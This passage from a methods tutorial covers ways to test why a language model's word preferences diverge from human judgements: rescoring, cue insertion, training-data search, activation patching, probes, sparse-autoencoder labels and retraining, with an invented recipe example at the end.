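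| Match the message | May shrink | May shrink | Shrinks if people were judging grammar | Remains |
| Insert and remove the suspected cue | Other tokens have a similar effect | Cue matters where it is informative | Cue has no special effect | Cue matters even where it is irrelevant |
| Compare models trained on other data | Remains if they are scored the same way | Shrinks if their data lack the subject | Remains | Shrinks if their data lack the accident |
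| Search the training text | No relevant pattern | Similar texts support the prediction | No relevant pattern | Only texts of another kind support it |
| Change the internal signal | No specific effect | Good predictions get worse | No specific effect | Error shrinks, good predictions survive |
| Retrain without the cue | Remains | Good predictions get worse | Remains | Shrinks |

These are tendencies, and several explanations can apply at once. The tests are ordered roughly from least to most work, and the easier ones mostly reveal problems with the score or the human judgements. Distinguishing correct statistics from a wrong pattern is harder, because in both cases the model has learned something that was in its training text.

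### Asking and scoring again

Asking people again can reveal human error, as it did when Staub, Wolf and Dillon let readers study a sentence on paper. The new question should also match what the model's score measures, and asking which sentence people would be more likely to come across is closer to probability than asking which is better English. If the sentence is about a specialist subject, some of the new participants should know it.

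Rescoring takes almost no extra compute because it reuses the same token probabilities. A researcher can compare the total log-probability with the mean, SLOR and PenLP. *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (2024) treats the power in PenLP's formula as adjustable. At 0, PenLP equals the total, and at 1 it corrects for length somewhat less than the mean. If the model still prefers the same sentence across this range and under the mean, length is unlikely to explain the preference.

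Correcting for word frequency requires knowing how common each token was in the training text. Tjuatja and colleagues could count tokens for Pythia, whose training text is public, but had to estimate frequencies for OPT from 100,000 texts that an OPT model generated. Hu and colleagues used a sample of web pages. A poor estimate could create a disagreement, especially over specialist words that were common in the training text but are rare in the sample.

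Token splitting can put the surprisal on the wrong word. The space before a word is usually part of that word's token, so a model doesn't predict that a word has ended until it predicts the next token. *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (Oh and Schuler, 2024) illustrates the problem with "I was a mat in France" and "I was a matron in France". GPT-2 splits "matron" into "mat" and "ron", so its probability for the token "mat" includes the chance that the word will turn out to be "matron". Much of the surprisal of "mat" as a complete word therefore falls on "in", because the model gave "ron" a high probability at that position.

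They correct this by moving the probability of the space back to the word it follows:

corrected p(word) = p(word) × p(space after the word) / p(space before the word)

In an invented example, "mat" has a probability of 0.0002 and the next word, "in", has a probability of 0.002. The probability of a space is 0.99 before "mat", 0.01 between the two words, and 0.99 after "in". The correction raises the surprisal of "mat" from 8.5 to 13.1 nats and lowers that of "in" from 6.2 to 1.6. The total stays the same, so the problem matters mainly for tests that examine individual words.

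A bad split can also hide a useful clue. In an example from *Words, Subwords, and Morphemes* (2023), GPT-2's vocabulary splits "tulips" into "tul" and "ips", and "bulbs" then has a higher surprisal than when "tulips" is split into morphemes. The example used simple models that use only a few preceding tokens, so the effect may be smaller in a large model.

If a disagreement disappears under a better-justified score, the original score probably caused it. But if researchers try enough scores, one may agree with people by chance. They should choose their scores in advance or test the best-matching score on new sentences.

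### Matching the message

If the disagreement remains, the researcher should next check that the two sentences express the same message. A simple way is to show people only the bad sentence and ask them to correct it. If most of them change "The moon emerge" to "The moon emerges", the researcher should pair the bad sentence with "The moon emerges" and not with "The moons emerge".

If the model still prefers the sentences that people reject, differences in what the sentences say probably aren't the reason. But this doesn't identify which words are responsible. Even when a model prefers the sentence that people accept, it may do so for the wrong reason.

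### Finding the words behind a preference

In *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's preference depends on the words that should decide it. They used minimal pairs that differ in a few "pivotal" words, such as "herself" and "himself" in "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself".

The researchers put both sentences into each prompt. The correct prompt introduced the first as grammatical and the second as its ungrammatical counterpart, and the incorrect prompt swapped the two sentences. A model that recognises the difference should assign a higher probability to the correct prompt. The researchers varied the wording and order of the prompts and averaged the model's accuracy over eight versions.

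They then compared the two prompts token by token, using perplexity, which for a single token is 1 divided by its probability. (Surprisal is the logarithm of this number.) Their first measure was the pivotal words' share of all the differences:

share = sum of |differences| at pivotal words / sum of |differences| at all words

Their second measure was the average share of a pivotal token minus the median share of all tokens. It also accounted for whether the difference favoured the correct prompt. They tested base versions of Gemma 3, Mistral, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 with 3 to 7 billion parameters.

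| Task | Pivotal words in an example | Pairs | Highest values on the second measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One real word among nonsense words | day | 250 | About 0.6 |
| Whether a noun is a living thing | waitresses, picture | 1,000 | About 0.5 |
| Matching a pronoun to a name | herself, himself | 1,000 | About 0.5 |
| Stereotypes | the poor, the rich | 1,286 | About 0.5 |
| Ambiguity | tree, it, trees, them | 2,097 | 1 |

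The nonsense task was a check on the method, since only the real word should matter there. Pivotal words had more influence than other words in every task. But high accuracy did not mean that the pivotal words accounted for a large share of the shift. On pronouns and ambiguity, models could choose the correct prompt even though much of the shift came from other parts of the text. In the stereotype task, even the full stops contributed. Prins and colleagues conclude that the pivotal words never fully explain the shift and that models also rely on other cues. But in their own results, the pivotal words accounted for the whole shift in some ambiguity pairs.

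The evidence for other cues is weaker than it looks. The second measure averages over the pivotal words, and the shares of all the words add up to 1. With two pivotal words, the average can't exceed 0.5 unless the median is negative. This is about where the results stopped in the three tasks whose examples have two pivotal words or phrases, so the highest values there could come from pairs in which the pivotal words explain everything. (The ambiguity results go beyond what the formula allows for several pivotal words, so those pairs must have had only one or the calculation must have differed from the description.)

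Swapping the sentences also changes the scores of words that have nothing to do with grammar. "Katherine" is hard to predict the first time it appears but easy the second time. If its probability rises from 0.001 to 0.5, its perplexity falls from 1,000 to 2. This drop of 998 counts against the pivotal words, even though it comes only from repetition.

Using perplexity instead of surprisal magnifies this. When a word's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.05, its perplexity rises by 18, but when the probability falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, perplexity rises by 9,000. Surprisal rises by 2.3 nats in both cases. Prins and colleagues chose perplexity so that very unlikely pivotal words would stand out, but it makes other rare words stand out too. They suggest that unstable probabilities for the nonsense words may explain why the check reached only 0.6.

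The method is still useful for finding words to investigate, such as the full stops. Scoring each sentence separately with surprisal would avoid most of these problems. Even then, a difference that appears at one word may be caused by an earlier one. If two sentences differ only in "herself" and "himself", that word causes the whole difference in score, including any part that appears at later words. To find the cause, researchers have to change the suspected words.

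### Inserting and removing the cue

A cue suffices if adding it produces the error, and it is needed if removing it makes the error go away. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, define these as probabilities for the correct label of a text. The same idea works for a model's verdict:

necessity = share of verdicts that change when the cue is replaced, among texts with the cue and the verdict

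sufficiency = share of texts that get the verdict when the cue is added, among texts without either

Suppose replacing the cue changes the verdict in 80 of 100 texts where the error occurs, but adding it to 100 other texts produces the error in only 30. The cue then matters in most of the first group, but it usually causes the error only in combination with other words.

A strong response to a cue doesn't prove that the model has learned a wrong pattern. Joshi, Pan and He contrast a director's name in a film review with the word "not". Replacing "Spielberg" shouldn't change whether "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" is positive. Removing "not" often changes a sentence's meaning, so a good model has to respond to it. The error would be to rely on "not" regardless of the rest of the sentence.

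A researcher can test an irrelevant cue, such as the director's name, by replacing it and seeing whether the verdict changes. Testing a word like "not" requires keeping the word and changing those around it, which may introduce a new difficulty. Joshi, Pan and He show how much this can matter with models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. These models can learn to answer yes whenever the two sentences share most of their words.

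| Sentences that share most words but where the answer is no | BERT-base | RoBERTa-large |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the models' usual test set | 82.5% correct | 93.6% correct |
| From HANS, a set built to expose the error | 12.9% correct | 56.2% correct |

HANS also uses constructions that were rare in training, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors". Some failures may therefore come from the unfamiliar constructions rather than the shared words. A large effect on a specially built test can make a model seem to rely on a cue more than it does.

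Random-token controls matter here, as in any insertion probe. When researchers remove the cue, they should also put random tokens in its place so that the text stays the same length. With these controls, the test can show that a cue changes the model's score, but not where the model learned to respond to it.

### Looking for the source

A quick check is to test a model trained on different text. If it doesn't make the error, the first model's training data may be responsible. The comparison is fair only if the models are otherwise alike. For example, Tjuatja and colleagues found that small OPT models matched human ratings better than Pythia models of similar size, but the two families differ in more than their training text.

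Agreement between models is also hard to interpret. Pythia learned from The Pile, and OPT learned from parts of The Pile along with Reddit and other sources, so both could have learned the same accidental pattern from the text they share. If the two models disagree, searching for controversial pairs, as Golan and colleagues did, can provide more examples to study.

Searching the training text gives more direct evidence, but few developers publish theirs. The Allen Institute for AI does so for its OLMo models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of an OLMo model's training text for passages that match the model's answer word for word. The search takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer. It is this fast because the index lists every position in the training text in alphabetical order of the text that follows, so the tool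 can look up a phrase much like a word in a dictionary.

Infini-gram, the search engine underneath OLMoTrace, is better suited to finding a short cue than OLMoTrace itself because it can count every occurrence of a phrase. To avoid cluttering the screen, OLMoTrace shows only the matches whose words are least likely to occur together by chance, which favours long passages and rare words. For a typical answer of 458 tokens, it keeps at most 23 matches before merging any that overlap, and a common phrase such as "discussed about" would probably not be among them.

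Exact matching also misses a pattern whose wording varies, such as the planted dates, which differed from text to text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found a similar problem with code. When the researchers renamed variables, OLMoTrace still did well on passages of 7 tokens, but on passages longer than 15 it ranked the true source much lower than a competing method did. Each new name broke the passage into short pieces that matched many other programs.

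A count of how often a cue appears before a certain word is useful only if the researcher also knows how often this happens in texts like the one the model got wrong. If the word often follows the cue there too, the model may be right and the people may not have read such texts. If it often follows the cue only in a different kind of text, a wrong pattern is more likely. Liu and colleagues warn that a match between a training document and the model's output doesn't show that the document caused the output.

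### Changing the signal inside the model

Researchers can also use steering or patching to change the hidden states that seem to carry the pattern. Or they can use ablation to remove a signal, usually by setting part of the hidden state to zero or to its average value.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching in signals from "The Louvre is in" helps find the parts of the model that deal with the landmark. Patching in signals from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead find the parts that deal with the language. A patch can only reveal a signal that differs between the two texts, so researchers have to choose the second text carefully.

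The direction of the patch also determines what it tests. Copying a signal from a text without the error into a text with it tests whether the replaced signal was needed for the error. Copying in the other direction tests whether the signal from the text with the error is enough to produce it.

These tests can give different answers. For example, a model might make an error only when two signals occur together. Removing either signal stops the error, but copying just one into a normal text does nothing, so a researcher who only tries copying might wrongly dismiss both. If either signal alone can cause the error, removing one does nothing because the other remains. Some models also have backup parts that take over when researchers disable the usual ones. In work that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, these backups made up for about 70% of the loss, so the disabled part appeared to matter much less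 than it did.

Another weakness of steering is that a push in one direction can change several things at once, or force the model into a state it never reaches on ordinary text. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that successful steering shows only that researchers can control a behaviour this way, not that the model normally produces it by the same route. This limit applies even to strong results such as G. and Lindsey's steering of the surprise signal. Pushes of the same size in random directions can at least show whether the effect is specific to the chosen direction.

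#### Information that the model doesn't use

Training a linear probe is much easier than doing these experiments, but a probe can find information that the model doesn't use, because the probe learns its own weights for extracting that information.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied models trained on sequences of balanced brackets, such as "(()())". Probes could extract how deeply nested a bracket was, even in sequences unlike the training data, but removing the part of the hidden state that the probes relied on had almost no effect on the models' behaviour. A test with simple English sentences gave the same result.

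A signal can also affect a model's answer when a probe has trouble detecting it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied models that count objects in pictures. In the middle layers, changing the objects' hidden states affected the answer, even though a probe extracted the count from them poorly. In the last layer, a probe extracted the count accurately, but changing those hidden states no longer affected the answer. The middle-layer result shows that a failed probe is weak evidence that a signal plays no part.

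Probes can still suggest where to intervene. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a probe for true and false statements into smaller features and removed some of them from the model. Removing the features that most closely matched the probe's weights did not change the model's behaviour very often. Choosing features by how strongly they were active, as well as by how closely they matched, changed it 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often.

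Researchers often use wording that suggests more than their methods can show. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers about how models work internally, and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. For example, a paper might say that a model "encodes" a concept when the researchers had only trained a probe to detect it. This was a pilot study, and researchers in the field may use such words out of habit.

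#### Misleading labels

A sparse autoencoder is a separate program that represents each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands. These features often come with short descriptions, which another language model usually writes based on texts that activate each feature. A description can be even more tempting to accept as an explanation than a successful probe.

The blog post *Quote* describes a program that forces tokens into text while a model is writing. Its developers ran the finished text through Llama-3.1-8B and checked which features were active at the inserted tokens. One feature that consistently appeared there had a label about "an invasive species". This feature probably responds to text that looks broken, since the texts that activate it are mostly garbled grammar and special characters. The label could mislead someone into concluding that the model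 had noticed the insertion. The developers had also asked Claude to interpret the active features, and it missed this problem.

They examined only one layer, which they chose arbitrarily, and didn't change the feature to see what it does. The example shows that the label was wrong, but not whether the model uses the feature to respond to an inserted word.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, used token insertion to test such labels systematically. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best distinguished step-by-step reasoning from ordinary web text. For each feature, they then took a few of the words that activated it most strongly and inserted them into ordinary text. If the feature represented reasoning, those few words shouldn't activate it.

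Across 22 combinations, between 45% and 90% of the features responded at least weakly. In the 14 combinations for which the main results give a breakdown, between 23 and 66 of the 100 features responded strongly. Many "reasoning" features therefore respond at least partly to words that are common in reasoning, such as "wait". Ma and colleagues suggest that sparse autoencoders tend to learn these features because one feature can easily represent a recurring word, while reasoning can take many forms.

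The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro examine 248 of the features that hadn't responded. For each feature, Gemini tried to write ordinary texts that activated it and to reword reasoning so that the feature stayed inactive. None of the 248 passed this test, but it was demanding because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples. The result doesn't show that the models lack signals for reasoning, because those signals might be spread over many features.

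The same check would work for a feature labelled, say, "familiar phrase". A researcher should read the texts that activate it, insert the words that activate it most strongly into unfamiliar sentences, and reword familiar ones. If the label still fits, changing the feature can then show whether it affects the model's verdict.

### Retraining without the cue

The strongest test of whether a pattern came from the training data is to change the data and train again. Researchers can remove only the cue, or balance the data so that the cue no longer predicts what follows. Either is better than deleting every document that contains the cue, which would also remove a lot of other text. A control model should be trained on data with the same amount of unrelated text removed. Retraining a large model is usually too expensive, so researchers may have to use a smaller one or repeat only the last stage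 of training.

If the error disappears in the retrained model but remains in the control, the model needed the cue the researcher removed from the training data to learn the error. If the error remains in the retrained model, the model may have learned it from another cue that the researcher didn't remove.

This works best for cues that don't affect the right answer. Joshi, Pan and He found that balancing the data doesn't make a model equally accurate with and without a cue like "not", because the right answer still depends on it. Removing information about such a cue from the model's hidden states made performance much worse.

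### An invented case

The baking website introduced earlier, whose recipes all end with "Happy baking!", can show how the tests work together. The figures below are invented. Suppose the website also begins every recipe with "Serves 4."

A model reads "Serves 4. Grill the fish for four minutes on each side. Happy" and gives "baking" a probability of 0.60 and "cooking" a probability of 0.08. Its preference for "baking", measured as the difference between the two words' surprisals, is 2.0 nats. But 18 of 20 people say that "cooking" is the more likely ending. When 20 more people answer the same question slowly, 19 choose "cooking", so carelessness is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

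The measure seems sound. Each word is a single token, so length can't explain the model's choice, and neither word is likely to be the start of a longer one. "Cooking" is 2.5 times as common as "baking" in the training text, and correcting for this increases the model's preference for "baking" to 2.9 nats. The two endings also mean nearly the same thing.

The researcher suspects that the first line is responsible and collects 100 savoury recipes that begin with it. The model prefers "baking" in 90 of them. The table shows the model's average preference, where a positive number means it prefers "baking" and a negative number means it prefers "cooking".

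| Test on the 100 savoury recipes | Preference for "baking" (nats) |
| --- | --- |
| With "Serves 4." | +1.8 |
| With the line removed | −1.5 |
| With "Page 4." or a similar line instead | −1.4 |
| With "Serves 4.", in a similar model trained without the website | −1.4 |
| With "Serves 4.", after patching in the signal from "Page 4." | −0.9 |
| With "Page 4.", after patching in the signal from "Serves 4." | +1.3 |
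| With "Serves 4.", in a small model trained on the original data | +1.6 |
| With "Serves 4.", in a small model trained without that line on the website | −1.5 |
| With "Serves 4.", in a small model trained without other lines from the website | +1.5 |

Replacing the line changes the model's choice in 84 of the 90 recipes where it had preferred "baking", so the necessity is 0.93. Adding the line to 100 other savoury recipes, where the model had preferred "cooking", changes its choice in 85, so the sufficiency is 0.85. Adding it to instructions for assembling furniture changes the choice in only 2 of 100 texts, so the line suffices in recipes but not in every kind of text.

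Among savoury recipes in the training text that begin with "Serves 4.", 60 end with "Happy cooking!" and only 12 with "Happy baking!". A model that matched these frequencies would have a preference of about −1.6, but this model's preference is +1.8. The training text does contain 40,000 recipes that begin with "Serves 4." and end with "Happy baking!", but all except 50 come from the baking website. These counts are the strongest evidence against the explanation that the model knows something people don't. Without access to the training text, the researcher would have to rely on the model trained without the website, which might differ in other ways.

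Patching in a middle layer shows that the signal from the line is largely responsible for the error. Each patch shifts the model's preference by 2.7 of the 3.2 nats that separate "Serves 4." from "Page 4.", while patching an unrelated word shifts it by at most 0.2. After the patch, the model still correctly prefers "baking" in cake recipes. Retraining links the error to that line on the website, since removing other lines from the training data makes almost no difference.

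The model has learned a wrong pattern, in which "Serves 4." at the start of a recipe leads it to predict the ending of a baking recipe, though this may not be the whole explanation. The model still favors "baking" in six recipes after the line is replaced, so it may also respond to something else the website's recipes share, such as how they number their steps. The retrained models were also smaller than the original, and the original could have learned the pattern from more than one cue.
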